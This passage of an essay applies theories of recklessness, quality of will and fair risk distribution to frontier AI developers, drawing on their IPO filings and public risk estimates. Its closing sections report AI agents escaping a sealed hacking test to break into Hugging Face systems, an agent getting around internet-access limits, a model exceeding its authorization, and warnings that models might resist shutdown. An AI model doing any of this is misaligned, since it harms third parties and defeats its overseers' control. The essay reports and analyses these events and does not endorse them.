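In another of Antill's cases, a desperate man who has tried every lawful way of earning $10,000 burns down a house with someone inside because the death will bring him that sum in insurance. A second man burns down a house for insurance money while aware that someone may be inside. He could wait until he was sure it was empty, but he is impatient. Suppose he puts the chance of a death at 5% and avoiding the wait is worth $50 to him. He would have received the insurance money either way, so taking the risk gains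 him only the $50. Both men value a life appallingly little, but the impatient man values it at no more than $1,000, while the deliberate killer may value it at up to $10,000.

The result depends on the numbers. If the impatient man had put the chance of a death at 0.1%, his ceiling would be $50,000 and the comparison would reverse. A ceiling is also only an upper limit on how much someone cared. The desperate man might have cared nothing for his victim and tried honest work first because he feared prison.

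A more serious problem is that the measure uses the agent's own view of the benefit. A man who kills for fame, and who thinks fame is worth almost anything, gets a very high ceiling. Likewise, a developer obsessed with being first would seem to hold the public in high regard. Sarch avoids this by looking at the proportion between the weights a person gives to the reasons for and against an act. The man who kills for fame does badly on Sarch's measure because he gives his victim's life far too little weight compared with fame. But someone then has to decide the right proportion, and Antill had hoped to spare jurors that kind of moral judgment.

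Defenders of the usual ranking also argue that if the victim escapes, someone who intends his death has to go after him, while someone who merely risks it can be relieved. Antill accepts this but thinks it covers only half the cases. If a safer but less convenient way of reaching the goal becomes available, the reluctant killer takes it, while the callous risk-taker does not bother. Antill calls the readiness to look for safer means, and to accept some burden in using them, an "avoidance commitment".

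Antill seems to be right that a reluctant intentional wrongdoer can show more care than a callous reckless one, but intention still matters. Simons compares a woman who regrets having to kill for insurance money with one who regrets that her fire will kill someone as a side effect, and finds the first more culpable. Antill agrees that aiming at a death can add to blame. Since hardly anyone accuses AI developers of aiming at a catastrophe, avoidance commitments are the part of his argument that matters most for them.

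### Would she have gone on if harm had been certain?

A natural test of whether somebody cared about a possible harm is whether she would still have acted if she had been certain it would happen. If so, she seems not to have minded whether it happened. This kind of test is particularly useful to lawyers in Germany and the Netherlands, where the law can punish people who "accept" a possible harm about as severely as people who intend it. Simons notes that the meaning of acceptance is notoriously unclear.

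The test is too easy to pass when the harm would also ruin the person who causes it. An indifferent developer would stop if he were sure of a catastrophe, because he could not spend his profits after one. His stopping would show that he values his own life and money, but not that he values anyone else's. The test is also too easy to pass for ordinary risks. Very few people would speed to the cinema if they knew they would kill a pedestrian on the way, but speeding there is still reckless.

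Some people also fail the test without having done anything wrong. A doctor might run a vaccination campaign that will save thousands of lives but has a small chance of killing one patient. She might rightly continue even if she knew that one patient would die. Simons makes a related point about large-scale activities. Someone who plans to drive 700,000 miles over a lifetime can predict that he will, through no fault of his own, damage another person's property at least once, but we do not think he should give up driving.

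Sarch uses the case of Jill to raise another problem. A developer who would continue even if catastrophe were certain has monstrous values, but if she believes the chance is 10%, she has knowingly imposed only a 10% chance. Blaming her for a certain catastrophe would mean blaming her for something she was willing to do but did not do.

Antill's question about alternatives is a better guide. Antill asks whether the developer, given the risk as she sees it, would have accepted a reasonable burden to avoid or reduce it. Sarch's worry partly remains, because this is still a question about what she would have done. It matters less if a safer alternative was available, since her decision to look for it, take it or ignore it is then part of her conduct.

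### Proof, and regret that changes nothing

Critics often object that nobody can observe another person's attitudes. The objection has some force, but a theory of choice also depends on what the person believed about the risk, which nobody can observe either. Duff argues that we discover beliefs and attitudes in much the same way, from what people do, what they say when asked, and what surprises them. If a bystander had shouted to Miller that he might kill the man, we would have learned something different about Miller from the reply "Of course" than from "Good heavens, I didn't notice."

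The greater danger is probably that people will infer worse attitudes from the conduct of those they already dislike. Under the Model Penal Code, a reckless killing counts as murder if it shows "extreme indifference to the value of human life", and jurors get almost no guidance on what that means. Antill thinks this invites racial and other bias. He would have jurors ask a more factual question: whether the defendant ignored, or would have ignored, other ways of reaching the goal. Sarch describes a further safeguard from the legal philosopher Gideon Yaffe, which is to assume that a defendant differs from a law-abiding person as little as his behaviour allows. That seems a fair rule for judging developers too, especially those we know mainly through hostile news stories or their own publicity.

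Even so, a company's conduct may not reveal its motives. A company that tests its systems carefully may be trying to protect the public or to keep its customers, like the man who gives to Oxfam for the tax benefit. Outsiders can learn little about the company's attitude from tests it would have to run anyway for commercial reasons, and redefining blame would not change this.

Another objection is that regret is easy to express. If reluctance reduces blame, a developer could make herself less blameworthy by giving anxious interviews while building exactly what she would have built anyway. Simons answers this with a case in which a man fatally wounded someone in a game of Russian roulette and felt great remorse. A dissenting judge thought the remorse counted against a finding of extreme indifference. Simons thinks the majority was right to disagree, because how the man felt afterwards does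 not change the attitude with which he fired. Simons also thinks that a person who merely hopes nobody will get hurt, and does nothing differently because of it, deserves no less punishment.

This reply works, but it limits how much the quality-of-will view can offer the worried developer. Her distress counts in her favour only if it affects what she does. If it leads her to look for safer methods or delay a release, it is the sort of reluctance Antill has in mind. If it leads only to more warnings, it may still be sincere, and the warnings may help others, but she is taking the same risk for the same reasons as before.

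Although only conduct counts on this view, it still differs from a theory of choice, because a person can show too little care without consciously choosing to. She may fail to notice a danger, or never ask whether a safer alternative exists.

### How much care the three developers show

The worried developer can do well on a quality-of-will account only if she is reluctant in practice. Suppose that a year of extra safety work would reduce the chance of everyone dying from 10% to 5%, preventing 400 million expected deaths. If she believes that a year's delay would lead to 50 million deaths that her system could have prevented, and she still refuses to wait, then she is giving each life she endangers at most one-eighth of the weight she gives each life she hopes to save. It would be hard to call that reluctance. She might have a better reason for refusing, for example that a less careful rival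 would use the year to overtake her, but she would need some evidence for it.

The indifferent developer is the easiest of the three to condemn. He believes the danger is real, but it influences him only through his profits. If regulators and customers force him to adopt the same safeguards as the worried developer, the two developers' conduct may look identical, and Sarch might then find them equally culpable in criminal law. On Arpaly's account, the indifferent developer is still more to blame morally, because he responds to none of the reasons that make the safeguards worth having. Their conduct will differ when a precaution stops being profitable. Still, the indifferent developer does not want anyone to suffer, so he lacks good will but does not have ill will.

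Quality-of-will accounts make the most difference in the case of the confident developer, whom Alexander and Ferzan would not call reckless. One such developer might study the arguments for danger, pay capable people to look for faults in his system, and honestly conclude that the chance of catastrophe is negligible. He may be wrong, but nothing suggests that he does not care. Another might believe the same thing because the question bored him and he wanted to release his system quickly. He is like Miller, or the manufacturer who did no research, and his belief results from his indifference. A developer who suspected a problem and deliberately avoided learning more would be different again, since wilful ignorance involves a choice.

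Antill thinks that a person who is too callous to notice a risk may show even less concern than one who notices it and carries on. I doubt this is generally true, because the person who carries on has shown that knowing about the danger doesn't stop him, whereas the one who never looked might have stopped if he had seen it. Antill assumes that the callous person would have gone ahead anyway, but that needs separate evidence. Without it, a developer who never looked for the risk still deserves serious blame, though probably less than one who saw it and carried on.

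Comparing how the developer investigates other things would help to tell honest confidence from convenient confidence. If he pays for detailed revenue forecasts and has lawyers examine every contract, but gives nobody the time or money to ask whether the system could kill people, general carelessness is not the explanation, because he investigates carefully when his own interests are at stake.

More generally, conduct is better evidence of regard for others when the developer gives something up for it and gains little in return. She might look for safer designs before committing to a dangerous one, or keep paying for precautions that neither customers nor regulators demand. She might let people with no stake in the system's release examine it and give them the power to block its release. She might also say in advance what test result would make her stop, and then stop when she gets it. Whether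 developers have done these things is a separate question, and competition would make some of them much harder.

Such precautions may still not be enough. Duff discusses Mr Shimmen, an expert in a Korean martial art who was showing off to his friends by aiming a kick just short of a shop window. To be safe, he aimed to miss by two inches instead of two millimetres, but he broke the window. He believed that he had removed as much of the risk as possible. Duff still considers him reckless, because he knew that some risk remained, and even a slight risk to somebody else's window is too much to take just to impress one's friends.

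## Private gain, public benefit and the fair distribution of risk

The owner of the window that Mr Shimmen broke had nothing to gain from the kick. On a third view of unjustifiable risk, that alone is grounds for complaint. Taking a risk can wrong the people who bear it because someone else gets the benefits, even if the total benefits exceed the total expected harm.

Suppose a factory owner can earn an extra $50 million by switching to a process that gives each of 1,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal cancer. If a life is worth $10 million, the benefit is five times the expected harm, and a rule based only on totals would permit the switch. The neighbours could still ask why they should run this risk for his profit. If they each agreed to accept $10,000 from him, he would keep $40 million and they would have much less to complain about, although the total benefit and expected harm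 would be the same.

This view is about whether a risk is justified, so a developer who cares a good deal about other people could still impose an unjustified one. But a developer who knows that she is keeping the gains and passing the danger on to others is probably also giving their interests too little weight, in which case she may deserve blame as well.

### Risks that people impose on each other

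The legal scholar George Fletcher developed this idea in "Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory", a 1972 article on accident law. Two motorists on the same road endanger each other about equally, so neither has a special complaint about the other's ordinary driving. A pilot who flies over a house endangers the people inside, who pose no comparable danger to him. Fletcher called this a non-reciprocal risk and thought the pilot should pay for any damage on the ground, however carefully he flew. If two planes collide in the air, neither pilot has this claim against the other, because they exposed each other to the same danger.

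A farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot is in much the same position as the people in the house. AI developers could harm her, but she does nothing that could harm them. The risk is therefore not reciprocal, even though the developers might die in the same catastrophe. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) follows the legal scholar Anat Lior in applying Fletcher's framework to AI, and argues that developers should pay for catastrophic losses whether or not they were careless.

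In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil reaches a similar conclusion from the law on tigers and dynamite. Owners of either must pay for the injuries it causes, even if they took precautions. He thinks ordinary negligence law is too narrow. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the journey was worth the danger. Similarly, a developer that had run all the standard tests would probably escape liability without a court asking whether it should have built the system.

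Fletcher's principle determines who pays after an accident. It does not forbid the risky activity, so it supports a charge of recklessness only where payment is impossible or the person taking the risk does not intend to pay. For the worst AI risks, payment is impossible. Anthropic warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

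Weil would make developers pay extra damages after a near miss, to reflect the larger disaster that could have happened. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, these damages can cover a harm 1,000 times as large as the most a company could pay. The method stops working for harms well short of extinction. At $10 million each, 8 billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion. If a developer and its insurers could pay $200 billion, roughly the level beyond which Trout doubts that more liability would produce more care, covering that loss would require 400,000 near misses for every extinction.

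The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson asks for more than compensation. He starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, which would forbid driving and most industry if it were absolute. He therefore accepts a risk to someone if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage, but large benefits to other people would not be enough. For example, a cyclist can accept the danger from delivery vans because she also gets deliveries and the rules of the road protect her too.

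On Hansson's view, developers would have to show that the farmer in Malawi can expect to gain from a system that lets companies take these risks. They might well point to new medicines and better harvests. But the system should also be compared with alternatives other than having no AI. If slower development under public control would give her most of the same benefits with much less danger, the present arrangement is hard to see as fair to her, even if it leaves her slightly better off than she would be without AI.

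### What each person could reasonably reject

Contractualism is a more general theory of what people owe each other. According to T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if it would break any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject. To apply this test, we compare the strongest individual objection to allowing the act with the strongest individual objection to forbidding it. We do not add up different people's objections. In Scanlon's example, a technician at a television station is receiving painful electric shocks during a World Cup match. We should rescue him at once, even if this interrupts the broadcast for millions of viewers, because no single viewer loses anything comparable.

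Risk complicates the test because nobody knows beforehand who will suffer. On the *ex ante* version, a person's objection depends on her prospects before the outcome is known, so a small chance of death gives her a much weaker objection than certain death. On the *ex post* version, the objection depends on how badly the worst-off person ends up, however unlikely that person was to be harmed.

The philosopher Johann Frick describes a case in which they disagree. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and there is capacity to produce only one of two vaccines. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with a permanent limp. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.

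If a 1 in 1,000 risk of death is worth taking to avoid a lifelong limp, Vaccine 2 is better *ex ante* for every child, and nobody has grounds to reject it. On the *ex post* view, however, we should choose Vaccine 1, because we can be practically certain that about 1,000 children will die under Vaccine 2, while the worst any other child would suffer under Vaccine 1 is a limp.

Frick defends the *ex ante* test and Vaccine 2. In his book, Scanlon held something closer to the *ex post* view, but he later moved towards Frick's. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford had pointed out how much the *ex post* view would forbid. It would rule out flying, for example, because a plane will eventually kill somebody on the ground, and no passenger would lose as much from a ban as that person loses.

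The *ex ante* test has its own difficulty, which Frick acknowledges. In a hypothetical case, doctors can make a vaccine only by choosing 1,000 of the million children by lottery and performing fatal experiments on them. Each child has the same 99.9% chance of survival as with Vaccine 2, but after the draw the doctors must kill particular children who could not reasonably be expected to agree. Frick replies that each stage of a policy must be justifiable to everyone it affects. A developer could face the same problem if she released a system in good faith, found that it was harming people in one region, and left it running because the original gamble had been fair.

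The two tests also give different answers about the worried developer. Suppose she is right that continuing has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of delivering the benefits, which include a cure for a patient who will otherwise die this year. If she stops, the patient loses a 50% chance of living. If she continues, a healthy child loses at most a 10% chance. The patient's objection is therefore stronger than any one child's before the outcome is known, so the *ex ante* test seems to favour continuing. The *ex post* test compares what each person could actually lose, which is their life in both cases. Scanlon lets numbers break a tie of this kind, and far more people are in the child's position, so this test seems to favour stopping.

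The first result is hard to accept because the refusal to add up objections, which was meant to protect one technician from millions of football fans, here lets one patient outweigh 8 billion other people. Most contractualists would presumably want to avoid this result, perhaps by letting numbers count when everybody's life is at stake. The legal scholar Barbara Fried argues that contractualists who discount objections by probability end up close to the cost-benefit reasoning they wanted to avoid. She is clearly right if everyone faces the same odds, since what is best for each person's prospects is also best on average.

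### How private profit enters

Profit benefits the people who receive it, but it cannot justify much danger. When Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, it was worth $1.5 trillion at the offer price, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). At $10 million a life, that is equivalent to 150,000 lives. Even if all of that value counted as a benefit, it would outweigh the risk of killing all 8 billion people only if the chance of doing so was below about 1 in 53,000. A developer who thinks the chance is 10% is taking a risk more than 5,000 times as large, so almost all of the justification would have to come from benefits to the public.

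Profit can also distort a developer's judgment of those benefits and of the danger. Trout describes a form of the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bidder at an auction to have overestimated what the prize is worth. Suppose ten companies study the same danger, which is really 5%, and their honest estimates range from 1% to 12%. The company that estimated 1% will probably invest fastest and worry least, so it may well come to lead the industry. This can happen even if nobody is greedy or dishonest. A leading developer therefore has a reason to distrust its own estimate and to let people who will not profit check it.

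Profit need not make a risk worse. Patients do not think a surgeon reckless for charging for an operation they need, and society often relies on profit to get useful things made. Her fee is a problem only if she would not recommend the operation without it. Likewise, a developer's profit is harmless if a careful person with no stake in the company would make the same decisions.

Drug makers and airlines show how a society can let companies profit from activities that endanger people. A drug maker must persuade a regulator, which has no share in the profits, that a new drug does more good than harm. Most of the remaining risk falls on patients who hope to benefit. American vaccine makers also pay a tax on each dose, which funds compensation for the few people vaccines injure. Airline passengers choose to fly. People under the flight path have less choice, but the danger to them is tiny and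 airlines carry insurance for it.

A regulator's acceptance counts for less if the company has misled the regulator. Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the American aviation regulator about flight-control software on the 737 MAX, which crashed twice, killing 346 people. Boeing's conduct was so hard to defend because of the deception, not because the company made a profit.

Frontier developers have no comparable licence. They largely decide for themselves when a system is safe enough, and the worst risks fall on people who never chose to use it. Weil mentions an approval system like the one for drugs as a possible fallback if near misses turn out too rare for liability to work.

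### What Anthropic and OpenAI stand to gain

Anthropic publicly filed its IPO prospectus in October 2026. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that revenue reached $33.24 billion over nine months, although the company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. The share sale raised $81.3 billion.

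Each of the seven founders held about 240 million shares and sold 3,378,378 of them in the offering, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At $83 a share, each received about $280 million before costs and kept a stake worth nearly $20 billion. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would leave each with about $4 billion at that price.

The company also has reasons to keep growing that do not depend on anyone's greed. The Tech Portal reports that it has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so a long pause would be very expensive.

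Mint adds that Anthropic effectively put its market opportunity at $40 trillion, the value of the work that the world's "knowledge workers" did in 2025. Much of that sum is people's wages, so even without a catastrophe, some of the people exposed to the danger could lose income to the companies that created it.

To share its gains, Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval, and a further 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value, if the board agrees (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The fund, a wholly owned subsidiary, might make large donations or pay particular groups directly. Anthropic says that, with the founders' pledges and a scheme that matches employees' donations, about 20% of its shares are now dedicated to the public good (Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*).

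The initial 5% was worth about $75 billion at the offer price, or $9 for each person in the world. At $10 million a life, $9 would be roughly fair compensation for a one-in-a-million risk of death. It would be far too little for a 10% risk, which would require $1 million per person. However, the fund is not meant as compensation for danger, and Anthropic's main offer to the public is the technology itself.

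Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. The company warned investors that this duty could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The founders control 50.1% of votes on most other matters.

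These arrangements protect Anthropic from impatient shareholders but give outsiders little power over it. Experts told ABC News (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026) that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Members of the public, such as farmers in Malawi, have no say, and even a trustee who wanted to block a release would have to act through the directors.

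OpenAI has published less about its finances. It filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has signalled that the sale will not go ahead for now, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*. The Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at around $40 billion a year in the summer, against Anthropic's $65 billion. Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, so his personal stake, at least then, was very different from Dario Amodei's.

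OpenAI once capped what its investors could earn, with anything above the cap going to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap in October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. Under terms agreed with Delaware's attorney general, those directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. On paper, this is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance the two. It is uncertain how much the rule restrains OpenAI, because mostly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company after the change.

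After the share sale, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that systems are safe and will stay under human control, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A few days earlier, Cornell professor Sarah Kreps told ABC News that the real test will come if the public benefit becomes costly.

### Who has agreed to the risk

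Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump across an opening bridge with a family in the back. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the taxi. The driver asks his passengers first. Häggström thinks AI companies owe the public more restraint than the driver owes his passengers, since the companies are risking far more lives and have asked almost nobody.

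Häggström thinks that developers need collective, democratic consent, but not the consent of every individual. Some people will object to almost any large project, so individual vetoes would have stopped most of the technological progress that made societies rich. He reports Hansson's view that it would be wrong to call anything weaker than an individual veto "informed consent", because people could not opt out. He therefore gives up on applying this medical idea to whole societies. He thinks democratic consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it.

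People would also have to understand what they were agreeing to. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept from AI development their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% chance of extinction, the total chance would exceed 50% after 35 releases, so someone who consented to the risk of one release would not have consented to the risk of the whole series.

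Developers can reply that elected governments know about the warnings and could stop development, but have so far let it continue. This reply has some merit, because voters delegate most decisions about dangerous industries, as they did with air travel. California's legislature passed a bill on frontier AI safety in 2024, and an elected governor vetoed it. He had the authority to make that decision, whether or not he was right.

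But a government's failure to forbid something is weaker than approval. A drug maker cannot start selling a drug just because no politician has banned it. Governments may also hold back for fear of falling behind other countries, or because the industry has lobbied them. Weil describes a letter in which Anthropic opposed an early version of the California bill and asked lawmakers to focus on companies that had caused actual catastrophes. Anthropic later said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A developer that helped weaken a restriction can hardly cite its absence as proof of public consent, though one that asked for binding rules and was refused has a better case.

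Americans also make up only about 4% of the world's population, so even a clear vote by all of them would not show that anyone else had agreed.

Polls suggest that most Americans want more caution in AI development. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred speed. That autumn, a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults found that 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be built, while 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI and chose the survey's questions, but Gallup's results point the same way. Neither poll asked people what chance of catastrophe they would accept in return for, say, a cure for cancer.

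### What would settle the dispute

Better evidence about consent is the easiest part to get. Governments could convene representative groups of citizens in many countries, give them the full range of risk estimates and the strongest case for the benefits, and ask whether companies should go ahead now, wait or stop. If most people, including those in poor countries, agreed to a stated level of risk, the complaint that developers are gambling with other people's lives would be much weaker. If they refused, a developer would need a very good reason to go ahead anyway.

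Knowing who will receive the benefits would also help. Binding commitments to supply new medicines cheaply in poor countries would make it more plausible that the people exposed to the risk gain from the system as a whole.

Some of the disagreement would remain, because no poll or prospectus can show which view of risk is right. Someone who judges risks only by their total expected harms and benefits will think a good enough gamble is justified regardless of who profits or who agreed to it, while someone who accepts Hansson's view will not.

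## What developers know about the risk and what they do about it

Recklessness in the usual sense requires awareness of the risk, and the leaders of the main AI companies have talked about catastrophe for years. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman had written on his blog in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

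Neither statement gave a probability, but Amodei has since given several. In a 2023 interview he put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization at 10% to 25%. In September 2025 he told a conference in Washington that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he meant outcomes that could destabilize society, threaten human existence or involve severe misuse of AI.

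When Coxon resigned in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly backed him and said he personally thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was working on the problem but did not yet have a clear plan for keeping superintelligent AI aligned with human interests, DNA India reports. Joe Benton, a researcher who had recently left Anthropic, said there was "no way to oversee" the systems at the scale companies were training them, according to the Cyprus Mail.

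Anthropic described similar worries in the prospectus for its share sale, filed in October 2026. Risks to investors take up 93 of its 335 pages. In the most quoted passage, Anthropic says that without enough safeguards and oversight, advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic also warned that models might resist shutdown and that future models could inherit flaws that would be hard to detect, CBS News reports. People "within our organization" had raised the possibility of catastrophe, Anthropic wrote in a passage quoted in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*.

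### How much the statements prove

The State of AI, an industry website, argues that the prospectus is a different kind of statement from Anthropic's earlier warnings. For five years, talking about extinction did the company little harm and set it apart from its rivals. A prospectus is a legal statement to people deciding whether to buy shares, and a company can be liable if it misleads them.

Liability is a good reason to take Anthropic's IPO filing seriously, but it mostly pushes companies to disclose more. Shareholders may sue over a danger that a company left out, but they have much less reason to sue over one that it included needlessly. Lawyers therefore list remote dangers along with likely ones, so the length of the list is weak evidence of what anyone believes. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares Anthropic's 69,800 words of risk factors with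 Meta's 15,600. But Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that nobody accuses of endangering humanity, used 50,400 words.

A developer could also agree that advanced AI would be dangerous without enough safeguards while still believing that its own safeguards are enough. Anthropic is more direct about its own products in the filing, warning that they "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. But "may" could mean 1% or 50%, and Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic played down the danger quite a lot to sound like a normal company. The filing rules out a defence of ignorance, because it shows that Anthropic knows a catastrophe is possible, but it doesn't show that the company considers one likely enough to count as a substantial risk.

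Personal estimates are better evidence on that point. Amodei's 25% covers more than extinction, so it doesn't imply 2 billion expected deaths. But if extinction made up only one twenty-fifth of that risk, its probability would still be 1%, or 80 million expected deaths. Hubinger's figure is specifically for extinction, although he was speaking for himself and not for the company. Both men are guessing, and their figures cover AI in general, so they don't measure how much of the danger Anthropic adds. Still, people can be aware of a risk without a precise figure, like a driver who thinks there is a fair chance of hitting someone.

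Some people in Silicon Valley say that Amodei exaggerates the danger of AI to help Anthropic's reputation and business, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. He says that his concerns are genuine, that people can already check some of his claims, and that he will sometimes be wrong about the rest. Suspicion of his motives is natural, because warning that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful and makes the company sound trustworthy to business customers.

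The heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia have mostly played down the danger of AI, which would be odd if fear were a good way to sell it. Altman sounded much more worried in 2015, when he had nothing to sell, than in November 2023, when he said he didn't think we would all go extinct. According to DNA India, Coxon called the fear "not a marketing stunt" and said that executives and senior researchers express it in private but tone it down for the press. He had no obvious reason to flatter these people, since he was accusing them of gambling with everyone's lives. If he is right, their public statements may understate what they believe.

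The theory that developers' warnings of catastrophe are just marketing would also be a poor defence. A developer who only pretends to believe in a 10% chance of catastrophe, though not reckless about that chance, is deceiving the public about how likely it is to survive.

### People who think the danger is overstated

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers fears of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. According to the broadcaster TVW, he thinks the biggest danger is that a few organizations will control AI and, through it, the information everybody receives. The computer scientist Cal Newport disputes that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, are dangerous in themselves. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, he describes an agent as an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and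 carries it out. Millions of programmers use such agents every day, and he says no one worries about them going rogue in any alarming way.

The heads of two of the industry's largest companies have been dismissive of the risk for longer. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train frontier systems, told a magazine in 2023 that he had never worried about AI because it was only processing data. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was more hysterical than valid. In April 2024 he was more careful, saying only that he didn't think the systems anyone would work on in the next year came close to posing such a risk.

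Huang and Zuckerberg took different positions in September 2026. The Cyprus Mail reports that Huang rejected calls for a pause and said that increasingly powerful systems were essential for progress. Zuckerberg argued that liability would keep each company careful, which presupposes that serious harm is possible.

If LeCun and Newport are right, the danger is much smaller than Amodei or Hubinger believes. The awareness element of recklessness would still depend on what Amodei and Hubinger believe. But the actual danger would matter to whether the risk is justified, at least for anyone who thinks justification should depend on the facts as well as the agent's view of them.

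We cannot decide whom to trust from commercial interest alone, because Nvidia and Meta have at least as strong a reason to deny the danger as Anthropic has to advertise it. Huang and Zuckerberg may well be sincere. If so, they resemble the confident developer, and the question is how carefully they have examined the danger, which is hard to judge from a remark to a magazine.

### What changed in July 2026

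In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment it thought was sealed. A large group of its agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither company knew at first what was happening. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

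OpenAI did not know about this attack while it was happening, so calling the company reckless for the attack itself would require showing that people there already thought an escape was reasonably likely and ran the test anyway. If they had not thought of it, they were at most negligent.

From late July onwards, this defence is much weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic then disclosed several more attacks of this kind, including six on one day in September, after media reports had shown that the unauthorized activity went further than the public knew. The Cyprus Mail reports that most of the attacks had happened months earlier without the companies noticing. A developer who still assumes that his engineers would see a model misbehaving in time to stop it has to explain why these companies' engineers did not. Anthropic has accepted at least part of this point, since its prospectus cites the recent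 incidents as examples of the unintended results of autonomy, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction. Agents broke into some computers, and people eventually found out and stopped them. Newport could fairly reply that OpenAI had told these agents to hack, which hardly anybody tells a coding assistant to do. But developers who had worried in theory about a system leaving the environment they put it in, without their noticing, now know that it happens. Most accounts of how people might lose control of AI include this as an early step.

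### Pauses, releases and safety spending

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work after the summer's discoveries. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted its external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

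OpenAI went further in late September. After an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, the company said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had more safeguards, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI also shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorization in internal tests, according to a Reuters story based on Wall Street Journal reporting.

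These decisions were probably expensive, because models lose their commercial value fast. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the previous quarter came from models less than six months old. If OpenAI's sales are similar, shelving a finished model for even a few months could cost it much of what the model would have earned. Accepting such a loss is better evidence of regard for others than expressing worry is.

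Pausing isn't conclusive evidence of regard for others, because the companies also had selfish reasons to stop. An indifferent developer that feared lawsuits and angry customers might have paused for as long. The shelved release is the best evidence of regard, since OpenAI apparently acted on its own tests before the model did any damage outside the company. The earlier pauses came after agents had attacked somebody else's computers.

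OpenAI launched the original GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that as models become more capable, it gets harder to understand exactly what they can do. The company also admitted that it was increasingly unable to control or monitor its systems, but these concerns did not delay the release, the Cyprus Mail reports. OpenAI did limit the first release to a set of organizations, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. These precautions reduce the danger from customers who misuse the model, but do much less about the danger from a model that acts on its own inside OpenAI.

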